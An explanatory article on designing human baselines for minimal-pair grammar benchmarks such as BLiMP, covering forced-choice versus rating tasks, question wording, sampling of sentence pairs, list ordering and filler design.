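# Human baselines for sentence acceptability in crowdsourced forced-choice studies of language models

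## What a human baseline for sentence acceptability measures

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To test what such a program has picked up about grammar, researchers often give it two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, a benchmark of 67,000 English examples, start from this one:

- The cats annoy Tim.
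- The cats annoys Tim.

The two sentences form a minimal pair. They differ in one respect, here the ending of the verb, and the benchmark's author intends one to be acceptable and the other not. The pair's label is the author's choice of the acceptable sentence. A human baseline measures how well people do on the same pairs the model is tested on. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether a model that scored 90% missed the other 10% because of gaps in the model or because of labels that ordinary speakers would reject.

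### One pair, two tests

The model processes a sentence from left to right. At each point it gives a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, which may be a whole word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the sentence. Since the product is tiny, researchers take logarithms and add:

log P(sentence) = log p(word 1) + log p(word 2 | word 1) + … + log p(word T | words 1 to T − 1)

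The vertical bar means "given". The model gets a pair right if the labelled sentence has the higher total. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would give 50%.

Both sentences open with "The cats", which adds the same amount to each total and so doesn't affect the comparison. As an invented example, suppose the model then gives "annoy" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "annoys" 1 in 20,000. Suppose it also gives "Tim" a probability of 1 in 5,000 after "annoy" and 1 in 4,000 after "annoys". The labelled sentence is 20 times as probable as its partner up to the verb and 16 times as probable once the name is included, so the model gets the pair right.

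The name affected the result even though it has nothing to do with agreement. Warstadt and colleagues recognized the problem. A model could give "The cats are numerous" the higher total probability merely because "numerous" tends to follow "are". They therefore also tried methods that use only the probability of one critical word. The overall results were broadly similar, though results for some paradigms (sets of pairs built on one pattern) differed.

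In the forced-choice test, a person sees both sentences and is told to pick the better one. Picking "The cats annoy Tim" counts as correct. The task is deliberately similar to the model's, but a given model assigns the same two probabilities each time, so one run is enough to determine its answer, whereas twenty people may disagree. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, call the share of judges who choose the sentence labelled correct "support". If 19 of 20 people pick "The cats annoy Tim", the pair's support is 0.95.

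Both tests show only that "The cats annoy Tim" ranks above the other sentence in its pair, not that it is a good sentence. Schütze and Sprouse point out in *Judgment Data* that a forced choice doesn't show where either sentence falls on the overall scale of acceptability.

### Why the sentences in a pair have to match

A probability cut-off cannot determine whether a single sentence is acceptable. The probability of a sentence is the chance that a sentence drawn at random would be exactly that one, and this depends on much besides grammar. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, compare "I saw a cat" with "I saw a yak". The two are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a much rarer word. Length also lowers probability, since every added word multiplies the total by a number below one. Any fixed cut-off would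 also exclude some grammatical sentences, because probabilities sum to one. At most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and a lower cut-off only raises this limit, while a language has no limit on the number of its grammatical sentences.

Pairing can cancel these influences. The BLiMP templates produce pairs of sentences that are equal in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Some of the sentences are implausible ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but both sentences in a pair are equally so.

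Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give the formal version of this argument. They treat a sentence as the product of a message *m*, which the speaker wants to convey, and a small chance ε of a grammatical slip on the way. Under some simplifying assumptions,

log P(good sentence) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(bad sentence) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

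Subtracting one sentence's score from the other's removes the effect of the meaning they share. The difference shows how much the grammatical error lowers the score, which is what a grammar test is meant to measure.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences cancels out the effect of their messages only to the extent that those messages are equally likely. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", though only the second is grammatical. People mostly talk about one moon, and here the likelier message outweighs the grammatical error.

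*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) shows how much matching the two sentences in a pair limits the effect of word frequency. It rebuilds all 67 BLiMP paradigms with common, rare and very rare words. Across the seven base models compared, rarer words steadily lowered the probability of the acceptable sentences, but accuracy on the pairs fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and the rarest set. The losses were mostly on contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object.

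Evelina Leivada and colleagues see the need for pairs as a weakness. They argue that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a comparison already differs from people. They add that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues did find that the probabilities of the two groups overlapped heavily when they pooled unpaired sentences, even after correcting for length and word frequency, while the same models got about 80% of matched pairs right. They reply that this overlap is expected if probability also reflects the message. They seem right that the overlap is no evidence that a model lacks grammatical knowledge. But it does mean that a minimal-pair score measures how well a model tells two sentences apart, and a fair human baseline measures the same ability in people.

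### Acceptability and grammaticality

Acceptability is how natural or well formed a sentence seems to a speaker of the language, whereas grammaticality is whether the sentence obeys the rules of the grammar. People often use the words interchangeably, but researchers can ask speakers only about acceptability, because a speaker's grammar is a mental system that the speaker cannot inspect. According to Schütze and Sprouse, speakers report a perception, like a report that a light is bright or a noise is loud. Linguists then infer the grammar from many such reports and other evidence.

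The inference is needed because other things feed into the perception. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) lists syntactic, semantic and pragmatic factors, and non-linguistic ones such as sentence length. Sometimes these pull against the grammar. Take "The letter that the clerk who the new manager had trained lost was never found." It is grammatical, and hard going. Remove "lost" and the clerk no longer has a verb, which breaks the rules, yet linguists have reported that sentences with this kind of hole can sound better than the complete ones. (One later rating experiment failed to find the difference, perhaps because it had too few participants.)

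A large majority for one sentence therefore does not prove that the other breaks a grammatical rule. The Romanian benchmark *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 items in which both sentences are grammatical but one sounds more natural, for instance because it leaves out a pronoun that Romanian speakers would normally omit. Participants chose the expected sentence 97.1% of the time on these items and 96% of the time on items where one sentence breaks a rule, so nobody could have sorted the items into the two types from the votes alone.

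A support of 0.75 does not show that a sentence is three-quarters grammatical. Some linguists, including Lau and colleagues, do argue that grammatical knowledge comes in degrees, but graded responses alone do not establish this. People also give consistent graded ratings of how even an even number is, although evenness does not come in degrees. A split vote may equally reflect a dialect difference or a few careless participants.

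Pairing closely matched sentences can sometimes justify the inference from people's votes to grammaticality. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" are equally plausible, equally long and equally easy to read, so agreement is the obvious remaining explanation for a 19-to-1 vote. Matching the sentences makes people's impressions of them comparable, just as it does for a model's probabilities.

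### Three jobs for one set of judgements

Researchers use human judgements of minimal pairs for three different purposes, and often draw all three from the same data.

One is to check the labels. For each pair, the researcher needs to know only whether most speakers side with the benchmark's author.

A human baseline can also supply a single number to compare with a model's accuracy. For this use, the number's exact size matters, and so does how it is computed. BLiMP's human figure is 96.4% if one counts majority judgements and 88.6% if one counts individual judgements. Popa and colleagues report two quantities that are easy to confuse. Their participants matched the label in 96% of judgements, but two participants who judged the same item matched each other only 93.1% of the time. A model can likewise be scored against the label or against what people chose.

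The most demanding use of a human baseline is as a graded target. The researcher checks whether the model's margin, the gap between its log-probabilities for the two sentences in a pair, grows with the strength of people's preference. Hu and colleagues did this with existing ratings of English and Chinese sentences and found that the gap in ratings correlates with the model's margin. For forced-choice data, the target would be each pair's support, which has to be measured precisely enough to rank the pairs.

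An invented example shows how much these demands differ. Twenty people judge five sentence pairs, and then a new group of twenty judges the same pairs. The table gives the number of people in each group who chose the labelled sentence.

| Pair | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 |
| B | 19 | 20 |
| C | 19 | 18 |
| D | 18 | 20 |
| E | 7 | 6 |

The data are excellent for checking the labels. Both groups agree with the author's labels for A to D and reject the label for E. The comparison figure is also stable, at 83% of individual judgements in the first group and 82% in the second. But the data are close to useless as a graded target for the four good pairs. D has the lowest support of the four in the first group and ties for the highest in the second, so a researcher who faulted a model for not ranking A above D would be faulting it for failing to reproduce noise.

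A study can collect enough judgements to estimate overall human accuracy but too few per pair to identify faulty pairs reliably. Suppose 1,000 good pairs each get three judges, and each judge independently has a 90% chance of choosing the labelled sentence. The 3,000 judgements give a fairly secure estimate of overall human accuracy. But on about 28 of the pairs, two or more judges will go against the label by chance, and a benchmark author who trusted those majorities would throw out good pairs.

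Real data show the first of these patterns. Tang and Qu examined the individual judgements behind BLiMP, about 20 for each of 348 pairs. A majority of judges agreed with the label in all but 19 pairs, and even those 19 may not be faulty, since dialect or the task itself could explain the votes. But when Tang and Qu randomly split each pair's judges into two halves, the support values from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.537. The judgements therefore support most of the labels but are an unreliable basis for ranking one pair against another.

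### From linguists' intuitions to benchmark checks

For most of the history of modern linguistics, linguists made up example sentences and consulted their own intuitions, or those of a few colleagues, rather than collecting judgements in this way. Carson Schütze's 1996 book *The empirical base of linguistics* states that such judgements were most of the evidence linguists had used to test their theories, and that the field had no systematic method for eliciting them.

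Researchers also ran formal experiments with untrained speakers. A 1973 study by N. J. Spencer found that linguists and non-linguists judged sentences differently, and in the 1990s researchers borrowed rating methods from the psychology of perception. By the 2000s, researchers openly disagreed about whether informal judgements had led to mistaken theories of syntax. Large re-tests have since confirmed the published judgements for most of the examples they covered.

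Online labour markets, where people do small tasks for small payments, made such re-tests cheap. In 2011, Jon Sprouse published a validation of Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of these markets, for collecting acceptability judgements. A few years later, Lau and colleagues used crowdsourced ratings as a graded target for language models.

Researchers later used human judgments to check model benchmarks. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, gathered 10,657 sentences from linguistics publications, each with the original author's verdict, and had five linguistics PhD students judge 200 of them one at a time. The students' answers provided a rough ceiling for models and a test of the labels. The students' majority judgment contradicted 13% of those sentences' labels, which the paper attributes to scanning errors, missing context and dialect differences. A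 model that agreed with the majority on every sentence would therefore have scored 87%. A year later, BLiMP used minimal pairs and paid crowd workers.

Benchmarks for other languages have since collected human judgements in different ways. The Chinese ZhoBLiMP collected five judgements on each pair in a small sample, the Russian RuBLiMP relied on linguistics students, and the Dutch and Turkish versions used graded ratings instead of a forced choice. The amount of human validation still varies widely in 2026. MultiBLiMP covers 101 languages with no human validation, while 50 to 56 native speakers judged each item in the hand-written part of BLiMP-RO.

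## Choosing the judgement task and wording the question

The Dutch and Turkish benchmarks had people rate sentences, while BLiMP had them choose between two. The task determines which model score can fairly be compared with the human score, and it affects how many contrasts appear real in the results.

### Four ways to ask

A forced-choice task shows both sentences of a pair, usually one above the other. The other common tasks normally show one sentence at a time. In a yes/no task, the participant sees "The cats annoys Tim" and says whether it is acceptable. On a numbered scale, often called a Likert scale, the participant rates the sentence, typically from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable). In magnitude estimation, the participant first sees a reference sentence with a fixed value, say 100, and answers 200 if the next sentence seems twice as acceptable.

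In a yes/no task, participants may have different thresholds for accepting a sentence. Schütze and Sprouse add that nobody knows whether anyone's threshold coincides with the boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, if there is such a boundary. The task can also miss a participant's clear preference between two sentences, because both may be good enough for a "yes". Researchers have to look for such a preference by comparing the percentage of "yes" answers each sentence gets from many people.

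A numbered scale shows roughly how good each sentence is and how far apart the two are. Its weakness is that people use the numbers differently. One participant never goes below 4, and another uses only 3 to 5. Researchers usually correct for this by converting each rating to a z-score:

z = (rating − the participant's mean rating) ÷ the standard deviation of the participant's ratings

A z-score of 0 is then average for that participant, and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The conversion can't correct for uneven steps between ratings, though, and a participant may see a bigger difference between ratings of 1 and 2 than between ratings of 4 and 5.

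Magnitude estimation, which gives people a unit of measurement and an unlimited range of numbers, was meant to solve that problem but hasn't. Schütze and Sprouse review evidence that participants keep returning to a few round numbers and cannot judge how many times better one sentence is than another, perhaps because acceptability has no zero point. People seem to treat the task as a numbered scale with no upper limit, and their answers vary more than on an ordinary scale. There is little reason to use it for a benchmark.

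Forced choice shows which sentence in each pair participants prefer, and the size of the majority gives a rough idea of how strong the preference is. It needs no agreed scale. Pieper, Börner and Kiss note in *Identifying Non-Cooperative Participation in Web-Based Elicitation of Acceptability Judgments* that switching from a scale to forced choice also halves the questionnaire, since one trial covers both sentences.

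### How much the task changes the result

The best evidence on how these tasks compare comes from a test of linguists' judgements. In *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) drew 150 contrasts at random from articles published in *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. In each contrast, a linguist had marked one sentence as worse than a closely matched one. The researchers wrote eight versions of each contrast with different words and recruited 312 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each of three tasks, which gave about 100 judgements per contrast per task.

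Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, summarize the results for 148 of these contrasts. People significantly preferred the sentence the linguist had reported as better in 140 contrasts with forced choice, 130 with a seven-point scale and 127 with magnitude estimation. "Significantly" means that a difference this large would arise less than 5% of the time if people had no real preference. Seven contrasts showed no significant preference in the reported direction in any of the three tasks.

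It would be easy to conclude that ratings get about one contrast in eight wrong. They don't. The original paper, which counts 149 contrasts after removing a duplicate, analysed the same data in several ways:

| Contrasts out of 149 | Forced choice | Seven-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reported direction | 145 | 144 | 147 |
| Significant in simple two-sided tests | 140 | 138 | 137 |
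| Significant in mixed models | 141 | 129 | 127 |

The tasks hardly differ on direction, though magnitude estimation does slightly better than the others. They differ more in how sure a researcher can be that the direction is not due to chance, but this gap is small in every row except the last. Mixed models are statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between sentences. In effect, they test whether the contrast would hold with new participants and sentences.

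The experimental design probably explains much of that last row. In forced choice, each participant compared two sentences built from the same words. In the rating tasks, Sprouse and colleagues used a Latin square to distribute the sentences over eight questionnaires, so each participant normally saw the two sentence types in different words. For example, a participant would rate "The student was arrested" and a scrambled sentence about somebody else. The difference between the two ratings therefore also reflects how people respond to the words, and a mixed model treats that as uncertainty.

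### Why forced choice detects small differences

Besides matched words, forced choice has the advantage that participants compare the sentences themselves. If a participant feels that one sentence deserves 6.2 and the other 5.9, both get a 6 on a seven-point scale, and the preference is lost. When the sentences appear side by side, the participant picks the first. Ratings can also be affected by presentation order. Pieper and colleagues cite evidence that people become more accepting as a questionnaire goes on, so the later sentence may be rated higher because of its position. In a forced choice, growing leniency should benefit both sentences about equally.

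The same sensitivity makes the results easy to misread. Say that the difference a person feels between the two sentences varies around an average δ with a standard deviation σ, and that the person picks the labelled sentence whenever the difference is above zero. If the variation follows a bell curve, then

share choosing the labelled sentence = Φ(δ ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Ratings estimate δ, the size of the difference. A forced choice reflects δ divided by σ, its size relative to how much it varies. Imagine a pair with an average difference of 0.3 scale points and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another with an average difference of 3 points and a standard deviation of 2. In both, δ ÷ σ is 1.5 and about 93% of people choose the labelled sentence, though one difference is ten times as large as the other.

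Something similar happens with real sentences. The table gives four contrasts that Sprouse and colleagues tested, with average z-scores from the seven-point scale. Each row shows the published example, but the scores cover all eight versions.

| Sentence reported as better | Sentence reported as worse | Ratings | Chose the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is a table. | This is table. | 1.31 and −0.93 | 102 of 104 |
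| There has been a man considered sick. | There has been considered a man sick. | −0.33 and −1.07 | 103 of 104 |
| John believes without a doubt that his team will win. | John believes without a doubt his team will win. | 1.02 and 0.59 | 88 of 103 |
| The game was played wearing no shoes. | The game was played shoeless. | −0.62 and −0.68 | 69 of 103 |

The votes in the first two rows are nearly the same, although the ratings are three times as far apart in the first row as in the second. People rated both "considered" sentences below average, which a forced choice alone would not have shown. In the third row, both sentences are rated well above average. If a benchmark labelled the version without "that" unacceptable, the choices of 85% of judges would match the label, but presumably few of those judges would have called the sentence bad if they had seen it alone.

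In the last row, the ratings barely differ, yet two thirds of people chose the same sentence. Everybody may have had a slight preference. Equally, about a third of people may have had a firm preference while the rest guessed, since half the guesses would go the expected way (34% + 33% = 67%). Both would produce the same vote. Hofmeister (2012) raises the general worry that forced choice is the best method for finding an effect because its design "coerces participants to find a difference".

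Forced choice can also detect preferences that contradict a linguist's judgement. People rated "We proclaimed John to the public to be a hero" and "We proclaimed to the public John to be a hero" almost equally, but in forced choice, 65 of 100 preferred the second, which the linguist had marked as bad.

The number of significant contrasts is therefore a poor guide to their strength. With 104 judges, a vote of 63 to 41 passes the usual 5% test. Mahowald and colleagues argue that with a large enough sample, almost any difference between two sentence types would be significant, and that researchers should report the size of the preference instead. The same applies to benchmarks, where "significantly preferred" could mean that 61% of speakers chose the labelled sentence or that 99% did.

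### Is it the choosing or the seeing side by side?

Mahowald and colleagues also ran their own experiments on 100 other contrasts from the same journal, and there forced choice had no advantage. In each task, 92 contrasts showed a significant difference in the predicted direction, and 89 did so in both. One likely reason is that the rating experiment collected more data per participant, which can make up for a less sensitive task. Each participant judged 606 sentences, about three versions of both sentences in every contrast, whereas participants in the earlier study had rated each sentence type once. The discussion of reliability below covers how many judges each task needs.

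Forced choice differs from an ordinary rating task in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. To separate these differences, Marty, Chemla and Sprouse (2020), in *The effect of three basic task features*, built on an earlier comparison of four tasks by Sprouse and Almeida. They added six experiments, varying whether participants saw related sentences together or singly, how many response options they had, and whether the options were labelled.

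Showing the sentences together gave a clear advantage regardless of the response scale. A continuous slider, which has unlimited positions and few labels, was also sensitive, and it lets participants judge a distance on a line instead of thinking in numbers. Marty and colleagues also found subtle interactions among the three features, which they think need more research.

Much of the sensitivity of forced choice seems to come from showing the two sentences together, and a researcher designing a human baseline can do that without forcing a choice. A participant could see "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" together and rate each on its own slider. The ratings would show which sentence the participant prefers and whether they find either one acceptable.

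### Natural, acceptable or well written

Linguists use "acceptable" in a technical sense that participants don't know. Without a definition, some will take it to mean "correct according to the rules I was taught". Pieper and colleagues report that researchers often avoid this problem by asking about naturalness instead.

The wording of the question matters most where everyday speech and school grammar disagree. Given the invented pair "Who did you invite?" and "Whom did you invite?", most English speakers would probably pick the first if asked which sounds more natural. Many would pick the second if asked which is better written, because they would think of what a teacher or an editor would prefer. Both answers are sensible, but only the first is about the language people actually speak. If a benchmark covers a contrast like this and the people providing its baseline are asked which sentence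 is "well written", the human figure partly measures schooling.

Asking which sentence is "more natural" also has a problem, because a grammatical sentence can sound unnatural if it is stiff, long-winded or about something odd. This does little harm when the two sentences match closely, since the oddness affects both. It does more harm when one sentence is the more usual way of putting things. In the Romanian items discussed earlier, both sentences were grammatical, but the votes were as lopsided as those for real violations.

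It is hard to say how much the wording affects the results. Sprouse and colleagues asked which sentence was more acceptable, and Mahowald and colleagues asked which sounded more natural. Forced choice confirmed around 95% of the contrasts in the first study and 92% in the second, but the studies used different contrasts, numbers of judgements and rules for excluding participants, so the three-point difference can't be attributed to the wording. The similarity of the results suggests that neither phrase seriously misleads participants for contrasts of this kind. There are no comparable results for "well written", and the argument against it seems strong enough to avoid it. A published baseline should print the question word for word.

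### First impressions and practice

Acceptability judgements are supposed to be spontaneous, and Pieper and colleagues recommend making this clear in the instructions. People who stop to reason about a sentence are more likely to fall back on rules they learned at school. Telling participants to go with their first reaction should make this less likely.

Some sentences need a second look before a reader understands them, so hurried participants may vote against a correct label. In the earlier example about the clerk and the lost letter, the version with a missing verb may well sound better at first. In discussing the contrasts that failed in their study, Sprouse and colleagues raise the related possibility that people who don't know the intended intonation of a written sentence may misread its structure or fail to find one.

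Mahowald and colleagues had participants read every sentence aloud to themselves, which slows people down and makes them supply some intonation without inviting them to analyse the sentence. A sensible instruction for a benchmark would ask participants to read both sentences in full, aloud if possible, then pick the one that sounds more natural to them, without worrying about rules from school. A time limit would discourage them from reading both sentences in full. Participants in the study by Sprouse and colleagues worked at their own pace.

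Researchers differ on whether participants need practice. Sprouse and colleagues gave no practice for forced choice or the seven-point scale, which they considered intuitive enough. But in both rating tasks, the seven-point scale and magnitude estimation, everyone first rated the same six sentences, which ranged from bad to good. These ratings didn't count, so participants could see the range before their answers mattered. Magnitude estimation also required training, so participants began that task by estimating the lengths of six lines. Pieper and colleagues recommend six opening trials even in forced choice, covering three levels of acceptability.

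A forced-choice task has no rating scale to get used to, so practice trials only need to show participants where the buttons are and that two sentences may differ by as little as a single word ending. Six short trials take little time, and without them the first few real pairs serve as practice. The practice pairs should not come from the contrasts under test, and researchers should not explain the "right" answer after each one, because that teaches participants the labels their judgements are meant to check.

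Half the participants should see the labelled sentence on top and half below. Somebody who always clicks the top sentence then scores about 50%, and a slight preference for the top position cancels out across the group.

### Whether to allow "equally acceptable"

A participant who sees no difference has to guess in a strict forced choice. Across many people the guesses should split evenly, so a pair with no real contrast should come out near 50%. A third button would let people say that the two sentences are equally acceptable, which would help with a row like the "shoeless" one above, where guesses and faint preferences look alike.

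An "equally acceptable" option makes the answers harder to score. Suppose 20 people judge a pair, and 10 choose the labelled sentence, 2 choose the other and 8 choose "equally acceptable". The share choosing the labelled sentence is 50% of all participants, 83% of those who expressed a preference, or 70% if each tie counts as half a vote. None of these is the obvious one to compare with a model's score, because a model almost never gives two sentences exactly the same probability and so almost never produces a tie. People will also differ in how readily they choose "equally acceptable", so a cautious participant and a bold one with the same faint preference would give different answers.

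A plain two-way choice is better for producing a human accuracy figure to compare with models. When the purpose is to check labels, a third option is more attractive, but it should be split into "both sound fine" and "both sound bad". These answers point to different faults in a pair, and with a single "equal" button, the author can't tell which fault to fix.

### The case for ratings

BLiMP-NL, the Dutch benchmark, covers 84 paradigms. At least 30 people rated the sentences in nine handwritten pairs from each paradigm, and the researchers also recorded their reading time for each word. TurBLiMP, the Turkish benchmark, has 1,000 pairs for each of 16 grammatical phenomena, with particular emphasis on flexible word order and subordinate clauses formed with word endings.

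Ratings suit projects that compare sentences never shown together. For example, a researcher working on Turkish may want to know whether an unusual word order makes a good sentence less acceptable, and whether the effect is as large for people as for a model. Forced choices between a good and a bad sentence in the same order can't answer this. Even if 95% of people prefer the good sentence in each order, the two good sentences could differ considerably in acceptability.

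Another argument for having people rate single sentences is that language models score each sentence separately. A person rating single sentences does much the same, and the difference between two ratings is a natural counterpart to the difference between the model's two scores. On this view, forced choice gives people an unfair advantage, because they can scan the two sentences for the one word that differs.

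That argument is a good one when a study is about the margin, but it is weaker for accuracy, the figure most benchmarks report. Accuracy depends only on which sentence in each pair is preferred, and a participant who gives both sentences a 6 hasn't shown a preference. If each participant rates only one sentence of a pair, as in many rating designs, nobody has an individual score on that pair. The researcher can still compare the two sentences' average ratings, but this gives one result for the whole group, which is closer to BLiMP's majority figure than to its figure for individual judgements.

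Ratings don't settle whether a sentence is acceptable in an absolute sense. Sprouse and colleagues looked for the cut-off on their seven-point scale that best separated sentences linguists had starred as unacceptable from those they had left unmarked. Even the best cut-off put 27 of 285 sentence types on the wrong side. Some of these mismatches may only reflect linguists drawing the line in different places, but a benchmark author who replaced sentence pairs with a cut-off would face the same problem.

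Forced choice is the better match when the model's result is a percentage of pairs and will be compared with a human figure. Human judgements are then scored by the same rule as the model's, and differences in how people use a rating scale don't affect the result. To measure how bad a violation is, or whether the "good" sentence is good at all, researchers should collect ratings, preferably with both sentences on the screen. With a modest budget, they can run forced choice on the whole sample and add ratings for the pairs where the vote is close and for a random few of the rest, since even a vote of 103 to 1 may be a choice between two bad sentences.

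## Sampling sentence pairs and designing fillers

BLiMP has 1,000 sentence pairs in each of its 67 paradigms. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need about 186 hours to judge them all, so researchers usually have people judge a sample, often only five pairs per paradigm. The human baseline therefore depends on which pairs are sampled and which fillers participants see between them.

### Drawing the sample

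Studies usually draw pairs at random within each paradigm. The sample then includes every contrast, and if the paradigms are equally large, each has the same weight in the human score as in the model's.

The draw has to be random because templates produce bad pairs that their author didn't foresee. A template for verbs that need an object might yield "The guests devoured the soup" and "The guests devoured", which is a valid pair, but also "The guests finished the soup" and "The guests finished", where both sentences are acceptable. An author who picks five examples by hand, or who draws at random and then replaces whatever sounds odd, will tend to end up with pairs like the one with "devoured" and miss the bad pairs that the check is supposed to find.

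Five pairs is also very few. If a share *f* of a paradigm's pairs is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* pairs contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 10% of a paradigm's pairs are faulty, a random sample of five pairs has a 41% chance of including at least one faulty pair, and a sample of 20 has an 88% chance. Five good pairs are therefore weak evidence that a paradigm is sound. Even if 45% of its pairs were faulty, a sample of five would contain only good pairs about 5% of the time. With a sample of 20, the chance is already that low when 14% are faulty. Having more people judge the same five pairs doesn't help, because it adds no information about the other 995 pairs in a paradigm of 1,000.

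Five pairs from each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms make a sample of 335. If a tenth of all pairs in the benchmark were faulty, the sample would contain about 33 faulty pairs. It can therefore support a claim about BLiMP overall, but five pairs are too few to establish the quality of any one paradigm.

Some studies have people judge far more pairs. For *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a benchmark for Quebec French, twelve students who were native speakers each judged 1,761 pairs, which would take about five hours at ten seconds a pair. Popa and colleagues had two or three annotators check each of 6,000 additional Romanian pairs, produced with the help of a language model, and kept the 5,942 on which the annotators fully agreed. As a compromise, *UrBLiMP* (2025), an Urdu benchmark, had each participant judge about 190 pairs, around ten from every paradigm, with at least three judges per pair. With 17 participants,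 this design allows for up to 57 different pairs per paradigm, over ten times as many as in a five-pair sample, but three votes provide little evidence about any one pair.

### Lists and order

When the sample is too long for one sitting, the researcher divides it into lists and gives each participant one list. A simple equation connects the numbers:

participants × pairs per participant = pairs in the sample × judges per pair

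*Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching* (2025) tests sentences that switch between two languages. Its German–English sample had 335 pairs, each judged by three people. Five people took part and judged 201 pairs each, so both ways of counting give 1,005 judgements (335 × 3 and 5 × 201). Readers can check any published baseline in the same way.

Each paradigm's pairs should go on different lists. With five pairs per paradigm and at least five lists, nobody sees the same contrast twice. This also makes comparisons between paradigms more reliable, because a paradigm that appears on only one list is judged by only one group of people, and groups can differ noticeably. Popa and colleagues ran five experiments with different participants and reused a few pairs across experiments. On ten pairs about clitic doubling, in which a short pronoun repeats the object of the verb, one group chose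 the labelled sentence 97.2% of the time and another 93.0%. On five pairs about nouns derived from verbs, the two groups were much closer, at 93.9% and 95.2%. Including a few of the same pairs on every list would show how far the groups differ.

Each participant should get the trials in a new random order. People judge a sentence partly against the ones they have just seen, and they get tired. In a fixed order, participants would always judge the same pairs last, when they are tired.

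The order of the two sentences within each pair also needs to be shuffled separately for each participant. Popa and colleagues shuffled the trials but kept the order within each pair fixed, with the labelled sentence first in half of the trials, so a preference for the first position still distorts the figures for individual pairs. Suppose 4% of answers are clicks on the first sentence without reading, and the remaining answers match the label 95% of the time. A pair with the labelled sentence first gets a support of about 0.95, while an equally good pair with it second gets 0.91. This matters little for checking labels, but anyone who ranks pairs by support would be ranking them partly by sentence order.

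### What fillers do

A filler is a trial that doesn't test the contrast under study. According to Schütze and Sprouse, fillers thin out the test trials, so participants are less likely to notice the contrast and start answering by a conscious rule, and they let the researcher design the experiment so that participants use each possible answer about equally often. Pieper and colleagues add that fillers keep test trials apart, because a sentence can influence the judgement of a similar one immediately after it.

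Balancing good and bad sentences matters most in rating tasks, where a run of bad sentences may push someone's ratings towards one end of the scale. A forced-choice pair with one good and one bad sentence is already balanced, but the size of the difference between them still matters. If the fillers contain only glaring errors, participants may stop noticing subtle ones, so Pieper and colleagues strongly recommend fillers whose acceptability matches that of the test sentences.

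Fillers are useful in forced choice because participants remember earlier trials. Someone who has just seen eight agreement errors will look straight at the verb in the ninth pair. Schütze and Sprouse call each trial "an isolated experiment unto itself", since a participant can compare two sentences without having seen any others, which seems to count against fillers. They are right that the task needs no shared scale, but earlier trials can still affect how participants read later ones.

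### Six kinds of filler

Suppose the test contrast is agreement between a plural subject and its verb when a singular noun comes between them:

- The drawings by the child look cheerful.
- The drawings by the child looks cheerful.

Pieper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of filler and illustrate some of them in German. The English examples below are invented.

| Filler | Better sentence | Worse sentence |
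|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filler | Maria enjoys painting old boats. | Maria enjoys to paint old boats. |
| Calibration trial | Dan opened the window. | Dan the window opened. |
| Pseudo-filler | The songs by the band made everyone dance. | The songs by the band made everyone to dance. |
| Unrelated control item | My sister bought a new bicycle. | My sister a bought new bicycle. |
| Related control item | The poems by the teacher sound sad. | The poems the by teacher sound sad. |
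| Attention item | Can you tell me who left the gate open? I hope it wasn't one of us. | Can you tell me who left the gate open? I hope it wasn't one us of. |

Ordinary fillers hide what the study is testing, so they should look like the test trials on the surface. In the German study that Pieper and colleagues use as an example, the test pairs differed in word order, and so did the fillers. In the agreement example, the choice in the filler about Maria also depends on the form of a verb, but for a different reason.

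Calibration trials are the six opening practice trials described earlier. Participants don't need to know that they are practice.

A pseudo-filler shares the most noticeable feature of the test sentences but not the contrast they test. If every sentence with a subject like "The drawings by the child" contained an agreement contrast, participants would soon recognize the pattern and stop reading carefully. The sentence about the band has the same kind of subject, but its error is elsewhere.

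Control items have an undisputed answer and help the researcher find participants who can't or won't do the task. An unrelated control item has nothing in common with the test sentences. A related one closely resembles them but contains a different kind of error, also undisputed, so experienced online participants are less likely to recognize it as a check. Related items also give people a reason to read the test sentences carefully.

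Attention items are meant to detect participants who cooperate but read carelessly. Each contains a small error that comes late and is obvious once seen. In the German example, the word for "not" is misplaced in a short sentence at the very end.

### Why control items need their own test

Pieper and colleagues object that it is circular to write a few obviously bad sentences and use them as control items. The study exists because the researcher's intuitions about sentences may be wrong, but the researcher would be using those same intuitions to decide whose answers count.

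A researcher from London might consider "The car needs washed" plainly wrong and pair it with "The car needs washing" as a control item. But many people in Scotland and parts of the United States say "needs washed". They would fail the check, and the researcher would exclude them as careless. Excluding them could raise agreement with the labels and make the published baseline look better.

Pieper and colleagues therefore recommend confirming the status of control items in a separate rating study, since a forced choice can't show whether either sentence is good in itself. Researchers need to test unrelated control items only once and can then reuse them in other studies, but they need to test new related control items for each study, because these are modelled on its test sentences. Pieper and colleagues credit the idea of pre-tested items to Gerbrich, Schreier and Featherston, who proposed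 standard items for English judgement studies.

### How many versions, fillers and trials

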